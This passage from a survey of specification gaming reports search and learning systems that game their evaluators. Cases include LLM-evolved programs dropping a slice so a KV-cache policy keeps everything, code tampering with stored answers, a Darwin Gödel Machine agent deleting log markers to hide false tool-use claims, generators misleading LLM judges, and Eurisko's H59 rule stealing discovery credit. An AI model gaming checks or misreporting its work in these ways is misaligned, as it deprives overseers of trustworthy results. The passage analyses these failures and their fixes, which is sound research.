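AlphaEvolve's predecessor at Google DeepMind was FunSearch, and OpenEvolve is an open-source engine of the same kind. Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, describe one round of OpenEvolve:

1. It picks a parent program from an archive, favouring programs that are recent and score well.
2. It writes a prompt containing the parent and a few other archived programs.
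3. The language model replies with an edit.
4. OpenEvolve applies the edit and runs the evaluator on the new program.
5. The archive has separate slots for programs of different length and style. The new program takes its slot if the slot is empty or the program there scored lower.

FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. On a grid with three values per coordinate, a cap set is a set of points with no three on a line, and mathematicians want to know how large one can be. The language model wrote only a function that gave each point a priority. Ordinary code then built a set from the priorities and checked that it was valid. Dharna and colleagues report that this led to the largest improvement in 20 years in the known lower bound. The evaluator had little room for a flaw, because whether three points lie on a line has an exact answer, and the model's function played no part in checking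 it.

### Exploits that use knowledge of code

Other evaluators were easier to game. Alexander Novikov, one of FunSearch's developers, told Dharna and colleagues that programs changed their own input arguments or global variables, and called library functions, apparently by guessing their names. Some returned complex numbers to scoring code written for real numbers. The square of an imaginary number is negative, so a sum of squares meant to measure error could fall below zero. Others returned lists of identical values, which triggered edge cases in the scoring rule.

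In one case the scoring code compared each program's output with a correct answer held in memory. FunSearch produced a program that found the answer's address and changed the answer to make it easier to match. This resembles the repair experiment in which a candidate deleted the answer files, but it requires more specific knowledge of how the test code runs. Novikov suspects that search is especially prone to gaming when a language model writes code that the evaluator executes, because there are so many ways to interfere with the execution.

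AlphaEvolve does not let candidates edit the evaluation function, but this protects only the function's text. One user interviewed for *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* said that the system had created a new type of list and changed the meaning of its length. Python's standard length function, `len`, calls a method defined by the object's own type. An evaluator that uses `len` to count the points in a solution can therefore get 1,000 for a list of five points, even though the evaluator's code is unchanged.

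The study followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments in three months. It does not count how many involved gaming, so we cannot calculate a rate of gaming from it. One participant said that often, when they thought the system was doing well, "it was cheating".

Some flaws can enter when people try to help the search. One participant wanted as few hyperplanes (flat cuts) as possible that together sliced every edge of a shape. Progress had stalled because the score gave no credit for getting close, and the AlphaEvolve team suggested giving partial credit with a high penalty for missed edges. Suppose the score is

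score = −n − λm

where n is the number of hyperplanes, m is the fraction of edges they miss, and λ is the penalty. A complete solution with six hyperplanes scores −6. Five hyperplanes that miss 1% of the edges score −5 − 0.01λ, which is higher unless λ is at least 100. The participant had warned that covering 99% of the edges was a very different problem from covering them all. With too low a penalty, the search would settle on the wrong one.

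### A compression policy that compressed nothing

The study by Poudel and colleagues shows every step of an exploit, including the code. When a language model reads a prompt, it stores a set of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word) in a KV cache, which it uses as it writes. For a long prompt, this cache can take up more memory than the model itself. An eviction policy determines which tokens' entries to discard. The search was meant to find a policy that discards most of the cache while the model still answers well.

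Each candidate was a short Python program with two parts. One part scored every token's importance, and the other returned the positions of the tokens to keep. The evaluator applied this policy and measured the model's accuracy on RULER, a set of tasks that involve finding information in long texts.

Suppose five tokens, numbered 0 to 4, have importance scores of 0.2, 0.9, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.4, and the policy may keep two of them in the cache. The starting program called a standard function that rearranges the positions so that the two most important come last, for example 2, 0, 4, 3, 1. A five-character slice at the end of the line then kept only the last two entries, 3 and 1. In two of four runs, the language model removed the slice, so the program returned all five positions and every token stayed in the cache.

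The evaluator never checked how many positions the policy returned. With a prompt of 4,096 tokens and an instruction to discard 88% of them, a policy that followed the instruction would keep about 491, but the altered policy kept all 4,096 and the evaluator still counted it as a compression policy. Poudel and colleagues noticed the problem because the scores were suspiciously close to those of an uncompressed cache. They restored the slice in both programs and tested them again.

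| Policy, at 88% compression | RULER score |
|---|---|
| No compression | 95.7 |
| Both altered programs, as evolved | 95.6 |
| FRC, the study's best honest policy | 84.6 |
| ChunkKV, an existing method | 69.2 |
| First altered program, slice restored | 68.2 |
| Second altered program, slice restored | 27.0 |

The exploit scored 11 points higher than the best legitimate policy, so selection would favour it. It also hid a large difference between the two programs. One ranked tokens about as well as an existing method and the other ranked them badly, but the ranking has no effect when the policy keeps every token.

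The exploit appeared twice in four runs of 500 rounds each, or about once per thousand edits, though two events give only a rough estimate. Dropping a slice is an ordinary programming slip, which is enough to explain the exploit. A search without a language model could also have found it. The same function already contained a line that returned every position when the prompt was short enough to fit the budget, and a search with GenProg's kind of edits could have copied that line to just above the function's last line, with the same effect.

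FRC, the intended solution, combines three measures of how much attention the model pays to a token and its neighbours. None of the four runs found that combination, even though the programs had access to all three measures. Finding it required replacing most of the scoring formula, whereas the exploit required only one deletion.

The exploit recurred in a longer run, although the starting file now marked the scoring formula as the only part open to editing. By round 1,073 the search had found a formula that used all three of FRC's measures and scored 90.7, close to FRC's 91.2 at the same compression. By round 1,264 another program had reached 95.6, but the language model had again removed the slice, this time by editing code outside the marked region. The search discarded the earlier program, which had not used the exploit.

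OpenEvolve applied the edit because it did not enforce the markers. Poudel and colleagues write in one passage that the prompt never mentioned the markers, but in another they say it included an instruction to edit only the marked region. They expect stronger reasoning models to respect such a boundary more often, but they did not test this.

Their main fix is a check on the output. A policy that selects individual tokens must now return exactly the permitted number of distinct, valid positions, and the evaluator rejects anything else before measuring accuracy. Policies that keep whole chunks of text cannot always match that number exactly, so they only have to return at least one position, with all positions distinct and valid, and the same number for every prompt in a batch. A policy that kept every chunk would pass this check if the search could change the code that selects chunks. Poudel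 and colleagues also propose a direct test for policies that keep everything, which would close this gap.

### Faults in checking correctness

Sakana AI published a hybrid, the AI CUDA Engineer, in February 2025. It searched for faster versions of the small programs that run on graphics chips, and Sakana announced speedups of 10 to 100 times. Outside readers tested some of the programs and found the claims did not hold up. Sakana then acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which in some cases let programs avoid the correctness check. FunSearch's developers and OpenEvolve's users describe exploits they caught themselves, but this one went unnoticed until after publication.

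A related system, the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), evolves coding agents that rewrite their own code. In one experiment, the goal was to stop agents from falsely claiming that they had run a tool. The evaluator detected false claims using markers in the agent's logs. One agent got a perfect score by removing the code that produced the markers, so it still made false claims but the evaluator could no longer detect them.

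Mathematical problems seem safer because a computer can verify the answer, but many verifiers only approximate the real condition. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner (2025) used AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, and report that it exploited such approximations. One of their examples is a requirement that a function be positive everywhere, which the verifier tests only at selected points. To see how this can fail, suppose that a function must never be negative and the verifier tests it at 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on. The function

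f(x) = −sin²(πNx)

is zero at every one of those points and negative everywhere between them. A finer grid does not remove the flaw, because a candidate can match the new spacing.

Terence Tao wrote on his blog that designing a verifier the search could not exploit took considerable human effort. The remedies included exact arithmetic and scores based on the worst case. In the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest shape that can get around a corner in a corridor, a shape might pass through a wall between two moments that the verifier checks. The researchers therefore counted only the parts of the sofa that they could prove stayed inside the corridor throughout. This score removed the exploit, and AlphaEvolve still rediscovered the best known sofa.

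This option disappears when the evaluator is a language model. Dharna and colleagues describe ACES, a system that generates programming puzzles and tries to cover every combination of ten skills. One language model wrote the puzzles and another labelled the skills each one required. In a test that began with only three puzzles, the writer began to put comments at the top of simple programs saying that they needed advanced skills. The labeller repeated these false descriptions, so the archive filled with puzzles that only appeared varied. The developers solved this by showing the labeller the code without the comments. In Rainbow Teaming, an evolutionary search for weaknesses in language models' safety training, the search also began to produce candidates that misled its judge. A judge that compared candidates with each other was harder to mislead than one that scored them singly.

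### A second agent that reviews the evaluator

AlphaEvolve's developers added a critique agent, a language model that reviews an experiment before the search begins. A run can take days and thousands of language model calls, so finding a flaw early saves a lot of computation. The developers listed the exploits they had already seen in the agent's prompt. During a short test run, the agent compares the proposed evaluator with those exploits and reports any weakness so the user can fix it.

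*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* calls the agent effective at identifying common exploits in advance, and users said it helped them find flaws sooner. But exploits still commonly appeared during the search. The size of the effect is unknown because the study did not compare experiments with and without the agent, and the paper notes that there is limited empirical evidence for tools of this kind. A search can also find exploits that are not on a list of past ones.

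The mathematicians relied on short trial runs. They launched an experiment, looked at pictures of the best solutions, fixed the evaluator and started again, often several times before committing to a run of several days.

### What evolution adds to the language model

If a language model can write an exploit in one edit, the evolutionary part may be unnecessary. The 2025 AlphaEvolve white paper tested how much evolution contributes to performance by removing it, so that the model always received the same starting program instead of earlier successes. The full system did better on both problems tested, but the comparison measured the quality of solutions, not gaming.

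Roughly, if one edit in a thousand removes the slice, 1,000 independent edits of the starting program have about a 63% chance of including at least one that does. Anyone who then kept the highest-scoring program would end up with the same exploit. Evolution would matter more for an exploit that needs several changes, each of which raises the score.

Evolution also contributed little to Poudel and colleagues' best honest policy. The researchers chose its three measures themselves after earlier runs stalled, and this hand-built version scored about 91.2 before any evolution. The search then adjusted the weights slightly, which added about 0.2. In related tests with at least 75% of the cache discarded, the resulting policy ranked first among the methods compared in all 12 settings, including those with a second language model that was not used in the search.

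FRC did worse on material that RULER does not represent. In an exploratory test with questions about whole books, it scored 0.10 at 88% compression, compared with 0.36 for an existing method and 0.40 for an uncompressed cache. FRC does compress the cache and help with retrieval, so this was not gaming in the same sense as the missing slice. It is closer to the enzyme screens, where selection improved the measured property and neglected the others.

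A similar pattern appears in a search whose results were good overall. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks. The search started from a known design, and its score combined false alarms with missed attacks. On separate test data that differed from the training data, the weighted error fell from 3.53% to 2.53%. The original probe missed 88% of attacks hidden in very long prompts, and the evolved one missed 5%. The new probes that the researchers designed by hand did about as well as the evolved one.

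The evolved probe was worse than the starting design at recognizing jailbreaks, known tricks for disguising a harmful request. It missed 11.3% of them, compared with 2.4% for the starting design and 42.3% for an earlier evolved version. Kramár and colleagues had kept jailbreaks out of the data they used to train and select probes, so neither step penalized a probe for losing this ability.

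## Eurisko and other systems that could alter their own credit records

Eurisko, a discovery program that Douglas Lenat of Stanford University conceived in 1976, kept its rules, its estimates of their value and much of its own code in one collection of records, and the rules could edit all of it. The rules therefore had access to the evaluator from the start, whereas the repair program that deleted its answer files had to find access by chance.

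Lenat built Eurisko to overcome a limit in an earlier program, AM (the Automated Mathematician). AM began with concepts from elementary set theory and a few hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, for altering and combining them, and it arrived at numbers, multiplication and primes. After about 200 discoveries, the share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to less than 10%, according to Johnson (1984), who interviewed Lenat for *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*. Lenat concluded that heuristics written for sets were of little help with numbers and that the program needed new ones, so he designed Eurisko to apply heuristics to other heuristics.

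### Records, tasks and worth

*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes each concept as a record with named slots. One such concept is the energy gun, a weapon in a war game.

| Slot | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| IsA | offensive weapon, defensive weapon, physical game object | The classes it belongs to |
| Worth | 100, originally 500 | How useful energy guns are on a ship |
| MyWorth | 400, originally 500 | How useful this record has been to Eurisko |
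| MyCreator | DLenat | The person or heuristic that made the record |

Worth ran from 0 to 1,000. The energy gun lost most of its worth after simulated battles showed that a ship could carry enough armour to make it harmless. A heuristic was also a record, with slots for its conditions, actions and its own worth.

Each topic had an agenda, a list of tasks with priorities and reasons. In a log that Lenat (1981) saved from a run that March, one task has a priority of 825. It is to find examples of perfect squares, on the grounds that studying them requires data, and the entry ends with a note giving credit to heuristic H7. Eurisko worked through an agenda roughly as follows:

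1. It re-evaluated the reasons for the top task. If the task's rating fell below that of the next one, it put the task back and tried again.
2. It collected the heuristics attached to the task's concept and to more general concepts, and ran those whose conditions held. They could create records, edit them or propose new tasks.
3. It recorded the time and memory used and the records created, and decided whether the task should go back on the agenda.

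Eurisko changed heuristics in the same way as other concepts. H12 had often been successful, so another heuristic led Eurisko to generalize it by replacing an AND in its conditions with an OR. The new version passed its first, quick relevance test much more often, but it was actually relevant no more often than before. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, such as one against replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions. It followed each of these only with some probability, recorded how they performed, and eventually kept two.

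### A rule that signed other rules' discoveries

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999. Lenat and his colleagues could not see what was good about it until they monitored it and found that whenever a new conjecture had high worth, H59 "put its own name down as one of the discoverers".

That is Lenat's own account. In Johnson's slightly different version, the rule looked for the concepts with the highest worth and inserted its name in their MyCreator slots. He may have heard this from Lenat. The Eurisko page on LessWrong, an online forum, adds that the inserted name caused the rule to be used more often. This is plausible, since Eurisko preferred rules with higher worth, but Lenat does not mention it.

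Lenat gives no formula for turning credit into worth, but a simple one shows how a rule could gain from undeserved credit. Suppose a rule's worth is the average worth of the conjectures that carry its name. An ordinary rule that makes ten conjectures, two worth 900 and eight worth 100, has a worth of 260. A rule that adds its name only to conjectures worth 900 or more has a worth of at least 900, even though it made none of them.

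H59 was therefore an exploit. The goal was to find heuristics that lead to discoveries, but the evaluator measured this partly by reading names that the heuristics could write. H59 may also have been easy to reach, because Eurisko already recorded which heuristic had made each new record. A rule would only need to take the same action whenever a conjecture had high worth. Lenat does not say how H59 arose.

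Lenat found this kind of exploit hard to prevent because the rules could edit any safeguard he added to the code. His solution was a small "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the system could not modify. To stop H59, that code would have to write or check the discoverers' names itself, but Lenat doesn't describe what it contained. The coding agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine that removed the markers from its logs exploited the same sort of flaw, since it could edit the evidence used to score it.

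A second heuristic, which Lenat calls even stranger, came out of a "daring but ill-advised experiment". It said that all machine-made heuristics were bad and should be eliminated. Because it was machine-made itself, and Eurisko happened to select it as one of the first to eliminate, "the problem solved itself". This was lucky, since in a random order half of the others would on average have been removed first. It was not gaming, because the rule's actions did not raise its own worth.

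Lenat's files contain an earlier version of the idea. *EURISKO and RLL paragraphs for NLM cannibalization* (1980) describes a hypothetical rule that destroys any record requiring too many statistics, and notes that the rule might eventually apply to itself. The later anecdote concerns a different rule, and Lenat reports it as a real event, so the resemblance gives little reason to doubt him.

Eurisko also damaged its own code while trying to make it faster. In Lisp, the language it was written in, EQ tests whether two things are the same object in memory, and the slower EQUAL tests whether their contents match. One of its heuristics was to replace a function with a faster one that could often be used in its place, so Eurisko replaced EQUAL with EQ in parts of its own code. This occasionally improved the code, but Lenat calls most of the substitutions "downright bugs". The heuristic allowed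 them because it required only that the faster function often work, not that it work in the code being changed.

### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko became famous for winning a war game. In the Trillion Credit Squadron tournament of the game Traveller, each player had a trillion credits to spend on a fleet of up to 100 spaceships. A ship had about 50 parameters with roughly ten values each, so there were about 10⁵⁰ possible designs for a single ship. The rules were over a hundred pages long.

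Lenat typed in 146 concepts covering the game's rules, and a starting fleet of twenty large, fairly fast ships, each with one enormous gun. Eurisko altered the fleet, simulated a battle, compared the winner with the loser and proposed general rules to explain the difference. It tested these against past battles or in new ones, then used the rules that held up to guide further changes. The ships became smaller, more numerous and more heavily armoured.

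Eurisko's 1981 fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Most opponents brought about 20 ships with huge guns. In a typical battle, Eurisko had 81 ships left against 15 after the first exchange of fire, 70 against 11 after the second, and 46 against 1 after the fourth. The fleet won all its matches, several because the opponent resigned.

Some of the advantage came from peculiarities of the rules. A hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100 and 82 became 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed a crew of 99 and put 101 people aboard. The first hit left 100, which was still enough.

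Another peculiarity turned up by accident in a simulation where an otherwise awful fleet could not be finished off, because its tiny, very agile lifeboat was impossible to hit. The tournament rules allowed players to withdraw damaged ships for repair, so a losing player with such a boat could leave only the boat at the front, repair everything else and start the battle again. Lenat explained this to his opponent in the final, who made a few calculations and surrendered.

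The organizers then banned repairs. Many of Eurisko's old designs became useless, but some of its general heuristics still applied, including one for choosing nearly extreme solutions. Eurisko won again in 1982 with a fleet made up mostly of very fast ships with no armour.

The rest of the story comes from later accounts. Lenat told Johnson that the organizers had announced the final 1982 rules only about a week before the event, and that after his second win they threatened to end the tournament if he entered and won in 1983. But in his own paper, which he revised in October 1982, Lenat looks forward to competing under the 1983 rules, so the threat may have come later. In some retellings, the 1982 fleet also destroys its own ships, which Lenat doesn't mention in the paper.

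### Unforeseen play and the part Lenat played

Lenat wanted to win the tournament, and his fleets won it within the rules, so for him the overcrewed ship was a solution, much like AlphaGo's move 37. The organizers wanted plausible space battles, so for them it was an exploit of a faulty model. Lenat calls Eurisko's finds "unrealistic loopholes" that would have little application to real naval design. H59, by contrast, failed by Lenat's own standard, because he wanted useful heuristics and it contributed nothing.

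The tournament also had no reality gap. In *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, Lenat (1983) warns that a discovery program working in a simulator is "trapped in whatever world the simulation defined". A program that experiments in a Newtonian simulator can't discover relativity. But Traveller was defined entirely by its rules, so tricks that worked in an accurate simulation also worked against people.

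Eurisko produced the fleets over 1,300 hours of computer time, and Lenat intervened about every 12 hours, or around a hundred times in all. Each time he went through the results, removed heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he "understood and liked". He divided the credit for the win 60/40 between himself and Eurisko and wrote that neither could have won alone. According to Lenat, the program came up with all the innovative designs and recognized the significance of most of them. But because his judgement was part of the evaluator, the fleets are weak evidence of what an automatic search would have found by itself.

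Two other details complicate any claim that only a machine would play this way. The runner-up in 1981 had a similar though less extreme fleet, with heavy armour, few large weapons and low agility. The game's designers had also used a computer method, applying linear programming to a different model of the same rules, but they missed what Eurisko found and became convinced that about 20 giant ships were best.

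### How well the record holds up

The tournament wins are better documented than the parasitic rule. Opponents and organizers saw the fleets, and a gaming magazine published the winning design in 1981. The rule, H59, is known only from Lenat's account and retellings based on it, and his paper does not print the rule.

Critics questioned the wider claims for AM and Eurisko early on. In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued that AM's performance was impressive but that its obscure techniques made it a poor basis for further research. *Some Documents on Am and Eurisko*, a later blog post, attributes part of the criticism to Lenat's use of informal pseudocode, which it says led critics to misunderstand the program.

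Lenat and John Seely Brown replied by explaining why the two programs appeared to work. AM represented each mathematical concept as a short Lisp program that recognized examples. The program for a set of sets, for instance, checks that something is a set and that all its members are sets. Changing "set" to "list" makes it recognize lists of lists. Because many useful mathematical concepts are short in Lisp, small changes to one often produced another useful concept.

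Heuristics did not have this advantage. Their conditions and actions could each run to over a page of code, and altering them produced almost nothing useful. Lenat gradually split this code among more specialized slots until the average piece had shrunk from 60 lines to three, and altered heuristics began to work. The shorter code presumably also made parasitic rules easier to find, since a short edit that keeps a rule working can also change what it gets credit for.

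Ken Haase of MIT reimplemented parts of both programs while developing his own, Cyrano. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1986) accepts the explanation but calls it incomplete. Multiplication was only one small change away from AM's starting concepts, so even an exhaustive search would have found it. He argues that AM's ability to form new concepts and use them to guide what it tried next mattered more.

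Haase (1987) shows how much AM's best-known discovery depended on its author. AM found an operation that replaced every element of a list with the symbol T, so that any two lists of the same length became identical. Lenat named the resulting lists "Numbers", connecting AM's useful representation to what people mean by a number. Haase also found that the method AM used to take this step could not be applied to its own results, which is why AM used it only once. He calls Ritchie and Hanna's criticisms "careful and well-thought-out". The paper does not mention parasitic rules.

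For decades nobody could check any of this against the program. Lenat said he had kept no copy, and he died in August 2023. That November a programmer known as White_Flame searched for file names from Lenat's thesis and found both AM and Eurisko in an archive of Stanford's old computer files (*Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO found in public archives*, 2023). In 2024 another programmer, seveno4, got Eurisko running in a modern revival of its original Lisp system. White_Flame reports that it needed "almost no changes".

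Nobody appears to have reported a new run that produced H59 or anything like it. The recovered files come from Lenat's Stanford account, while the Traveller runs used Xerox machines, so the surviving version may differ from the one that created H59 or may already contain the protected code. Failing to reproduce the rule would therefore not refute Lenat, but a run that did produce a parasitic rule would provide evidence that other people could examine, rather than just an anecdote.

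### Free riders in a chain of rules

A rule can also collect undeserved credit without altering any record, as in the classifier systems that John Holland developed from the 1970s. A classifier is an if-then rule that reacts to messages and posts new ones, and each has a number called its strength. Rules whose conditions match the current messages bid a fraction of their strength for the right to act. The winners' bids go to the rules that posted those messages, and rules that are active when the system succeeds receive a reward from outside. An evolutionary algorithm then copies strong rules and replaces weak ones.

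If c is the fraction a rule bids, P the payments it receives from other rules and R its outside reward, its strength S changes each time it acts:

S(new) = S − cS + P + R

The strength stops changing when cS = P + R. Suppose that three rules, A, B and C, act in turn, that only C receives the reward of 100, and that c is 0.1. C settles at a strength of 1,000 and passes 100 to B each time. B therefore also settles at 1,000 and passes 100 to A, which settles at 1,000 too. Holland called this method the bucket brigade, and it gives early rules credit for a success that comes several steps later.

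Another rule, D, might respond to the same messages as C but do nothing useful. If every active rule receives the full reward, D also settles at 1,000. If the active rules share the reward equally, C and D get 50 each and both settle at 500. Either way they are equally strong, so the evolutionary algorithm copies D as readily as C. With nine copies of D sharing the reward, C's strength falls to 100. Copies of D may eventually replace C by chance, and then the reward stops for all of them.

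D games the rule for dividing the reward just by being active at the right moment. Protecting the strength records from editing, as Lenat did with part of Eurisko, would not affect this kind of gaming.

In the late 1990s the computer scientist Eric Baum designed a system called Hayek, after the economist Friedrich Hayek, to exclude such free riders. Its candidates were small programs, or agents, that bought and sold the right to act on a problem. The highest bidder paid the previous owner, made its changes, collected any reward and sold the right to the next bidder. Agents that lost their money disappeared. Baum required that money be conserved, so agents could pass it to each other but not create it. He also required strict property rights, so only the current owner could change the problem or collect the reward.

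Suppose finishing a problem earns 100. One agent buys the problem for 60, makes progress and sells it for 90 to another agent, which finishes it. The first gains 30 and the second 10. An agent that buys the problem for 90 and does nothing can only try to resell the same problem. It may profit for a while from a buyer that pays too much, but that buyer will run out of money. It cannot share the finishing agent's reward the way D shared C's.

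H59 shows why both conditions matter. If each conjecture carried a fixed amount of credit, split among the rules named on it, total credit would be conserved, but H59 could still take half of the real discoverer's share by adding its own name. H59 would get nothing if only the rule that made the conjecture could be named. Without conservation, a rule that could not add its name to other rules' conjectures might still find a way to raise its own balance directly.

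Neither condition corrects errors in the reward that comes from outside the market. If the evaluator pays 100 for a wrong answer, the agents that produce it earn that money without breaking any of the market's rules.

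## Planners, solvers and numerical optimizers working on a flawed model

Evolutionary algorithms depend on random changes, and Eurisko followed some of its rules only with a certain probability. Planners, theorem provers and many numerical optimizers can work without randomness and give the same answer to the same problem every time. Some are also exact, meaning any solution they return satisfies the model completely. If gaming came from random trial and error, these methods should not produce it.

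### A plan with a missing precondition

Suppose a robot is in a hall outside a locked office. The key is in a storeroom, and the goal is for the robot to be in the office. The planning model allows five actions.

| Action | Preconditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the storeroom | robot in hall | robot in storeroom |
| Take the key | robot and key in storeroom | robot has key |
| Return to the hall | robot in storeroom | robot in hall |
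| Unlock the office | robot in hall, robot has key | office unlocked |
| Enter the office | robot in hall, office unlocked | robot in office |

The shortest plan uses all five actions in this order. If the modeller forgets to specify that unlocking the office requires the key, the shortest plan has only two actions, unlocking the office and entering it. Both actions are valid in the model, but the real robot would be stuck at the door.

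Leaving out a precondition never invalidates a plan, because every action is still possible wherever it was possible before. The five-step plan therefore still works in the faulty model, and the shortest plan can only stay the same length or become shorter. If it becomes shorter, every shortest plan must use the flaw, since a plan that didn't use it would also work in the correct model. A planner that guarantees the shortest plan will then always return an exploit, so for such planners the conditional claim is a theorem and does not depend on chance.

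The opposite mistake, adding an unnecessary precondition, only removes plans. The planner may then return a longer plan or none at all, but the mistake creates no loophole.

Real planning models contain both harmless and exploitable errors. *Extracting Lifted Mutual Exclusion Invariants from Temporal Planning Domains* (2017) cites a 2007 finding that several tasks written for the International Planning Competition had bugs. Planners reportedly took a long time to solve these tasks or failed, which is not gaming. The paper also describes a fault in the competition's Rover model. A rover's store should always be either full or empty, but an automatic analysis could not confirm this because the "drop" action was modelled incorrectly. A planner would exploit this flaw only if it made some plan shorter or easier to find.

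*Goal-constrained Planning Domain Model Verification of Safety Properties* (2018) proposes checking a planning model for action sequences that both break a safety rule and achieve the goal. The usual method searches for any sequence that breaks a safety rule, even if it doesn't achieve a goal. A planner won't use a sequence that doesn't reach its goal, so some of the violations found this way are false alarms. The paper argues that designers who change the model to remove them restrict it unnecessarily and may introduce real faults.

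Example plans can also expose a missing precondition if some of them are supposed to fail. The tests in *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026) include some plans that must run and reach the goal, and others that must fail at a specified step after every earlier step has worked. (PDDL is the standard language for planning models.) In the office example, a plan that tries to unlock the door without the key should fail at step 1, but in the faulty model it would not.

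Testing a planning model only on plans that should succeed cannot reveal this error. In one procedure from *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026), a language model keeps revising a planning model until a set of correct plans all run in it. A planning model with the right effects but no preconditions would pass this stage, although the procedure has a separate final evaluation.

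### Controllers that prevent their assumptions from holding

Reactive synthesis is a way of constructing a controller automatically from a logical specification. The user states an assumption about the environment and a guarantee that the controller must provide, and the specification is usually

assumption → guarantee

The arrow means "if the assumption holds, the guarantee holds". *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares this formula with what designers usually want when the environment is a partner rather than an enemy. The last column below gives the paper's scores for that case, and only the order of the scores matters.

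| Assumption | Guarantee | Specification satisfied? | Desirability with a cooperative environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| holds | holds | yes | 1 |
| holds | fails | no | 0.25 |
| fails | holds | yes | 0.75 |
| fails | fails | yes | 0 |

The worst outcome for the designer satisfies the specification. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a coach who promises to win a match as long as no player gets injured, and then injures a player.

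Their technical example is a system that receives requests, r, and answers with grants, g:

(□◇r ∧ □(r → ○(¬r W g))) → □(r → ○g)

Here □ means "always", ◇ "at some later time", ○ "at the next step", and W "until, if that ever happens". The formula assumes that requests keep coming forever and that nobody repeats a request before receiving a grant. Under these assumptions, the system must grant every request at the next step.

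A system that never grants anything satisfies this formula. After one request, the environment can either send another, which breaks the rule against repeating, or never send one again, which breaks the assumption that requests keep coming. The assumption fails either way, so the system no longer has to meet the guarantee.

GR(1), a widely used restricted form of such specifications, has stricter rules that exclude this exploit. If the violation of a guarantee would show at a definite moment, the system must keep that guarantee for at least as long as the environment keeps its assumptions of the same kind. But a guarantee that each request must *eventually* receive a grant is never broken at a definite moment, so the system that grants nothing wins again.

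Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, observed the problem in a working tool called slugs. They specified a maze in which a robot must keep visiting two opposite corners. A moving obstacle has two corners of its own to visit, and the robot and the obstacle must both pass through the same narrow gap in the middle. The specification assumes that the obstacle keeps reaching its corners, because the robot's task would be impossible if the obstacle parked in the gap.

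In the intended solution, the robot waits for the obstacle to pass and then goes through. In the controller that slugs produced, the robot waits for the obstacle to leave its starting corner, then moves into that corner and stays there forever. If the obstacle does not leave at once, the robot parks in the gap. Either way, the obstacle can no longer visit both its corners, so the assumption that it will is false and the robot never has to visit the robot's own corners.

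Majumdar and colleagues repeated the test on five mazes. They compared the standard algorithm with a new one that requires the robot to leave the obstacle a way to reach its goals. They then changed the rules so that the obstacle could jump over the robot, which made blocking impossible. The table gives the number of states in each controller, a rough measure of its complexity.

| Maze (columns × rows) | Standard, blocking possible | New algorithm, blocking possible | Standard, blocking impossible | New algorithm, blocking impossible |
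|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 | 46 | 35 | 50 |
| 3 × 10 | 34 | 1,401 | 1,119 | 1,513 |
| 3 × 20 | 64 | 5,799 | 3,926 | 6,000 |
| 25 × 2 | 94 | 2,144 | 744 | 2,318 |
| 63 × 2 | 397 | 14,259 | 4,938 | 15,465 |

The standard algorithm returned a controller that blocked the obstacle in all five mazes where this was possible. These controllers were about 5 to 90 times smaller than those that left the obstacle free, because a parked robot needs few instructions.

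The gaming here came from an exact method. The algorithm computes the set of situations from which the robot can win and derives a controller from that set, rather than trying controllers one by one. The specification rates blocking and the intended behaviour equally, so the exploit did not need a higher score. A random search would sometimes break such a tie in favour of the intended solution, but this procedure broke it the same way every time. The five mazes are variants of one design, however, so they are weak evidence of how often synthesis goes wrong on other problems. On three benchmarks that are supplied with slugs and contain no assumptions of this kind, the two algorithms returned the same controllers wherever a solution existed.

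The new algorithm requires that, at every point, the environment can still meet its assumptions, a property Majumdar and colleagues call non-conflictingness. Nobody can check this from a single run, because it depends on what the environment could have done as well as what it did. For the same reason, users cannot simply add it as another clause in a GR(1) specification. The new algorithm was about ten times slower in the first mazes, though in theory its running time grows at the same rate.

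The controller can still block the obstacle because of a fact missing from the model. The robot may leave open only one route to the obstacle's goal, and the real obstacle may be unable to take it, for example because it has to go back and recharge first.

Other remedies have different drawbacks. One is to check beforehand that the environment can meet the assumptions made about it whatever the system does. This would exclude blocking but also reject the original maze, which has a solution that doesn't rely on blocking. Another is to design the controller and its environment together, but the guarantee then covers only that environment.

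A controller can exploit a failed assumption even if it never causes the failure. Bloem and colleagues imagine an air traffic system that must work as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If 100 or more arrive, the specification allows the system to stop serving all of them. They suggest ranking outcomes so that keeping the guarantee still ranks above breaking it after an assumption has failed.

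Two recent papers address this problem. *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (2026) illustrates it with a robot that stands beside a door forever so that the door can never open, and credits earlier work, including that of Majumdar and colleagues, with a solution. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an audit that reports whether a robot controller can make its assumptions impossible to satisfy from every permitted start or only from some later situation, and which kind of assumption would fail.

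### Passing a check for an empty reason

Engineers who verify hardware had already met the same problem. A model checker is a program that checks whether a design satisfies a logical property. If the property is "every request gets an answer", a design in which no request ever occurs will pass. Beatty and Bryant called this "antecedent failure" in 1994, according to *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010). It is now usually called vacuity.

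*Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) gives a simple test for it. Take the requirement

□[0,5] (request → ◇[0,10] answer)

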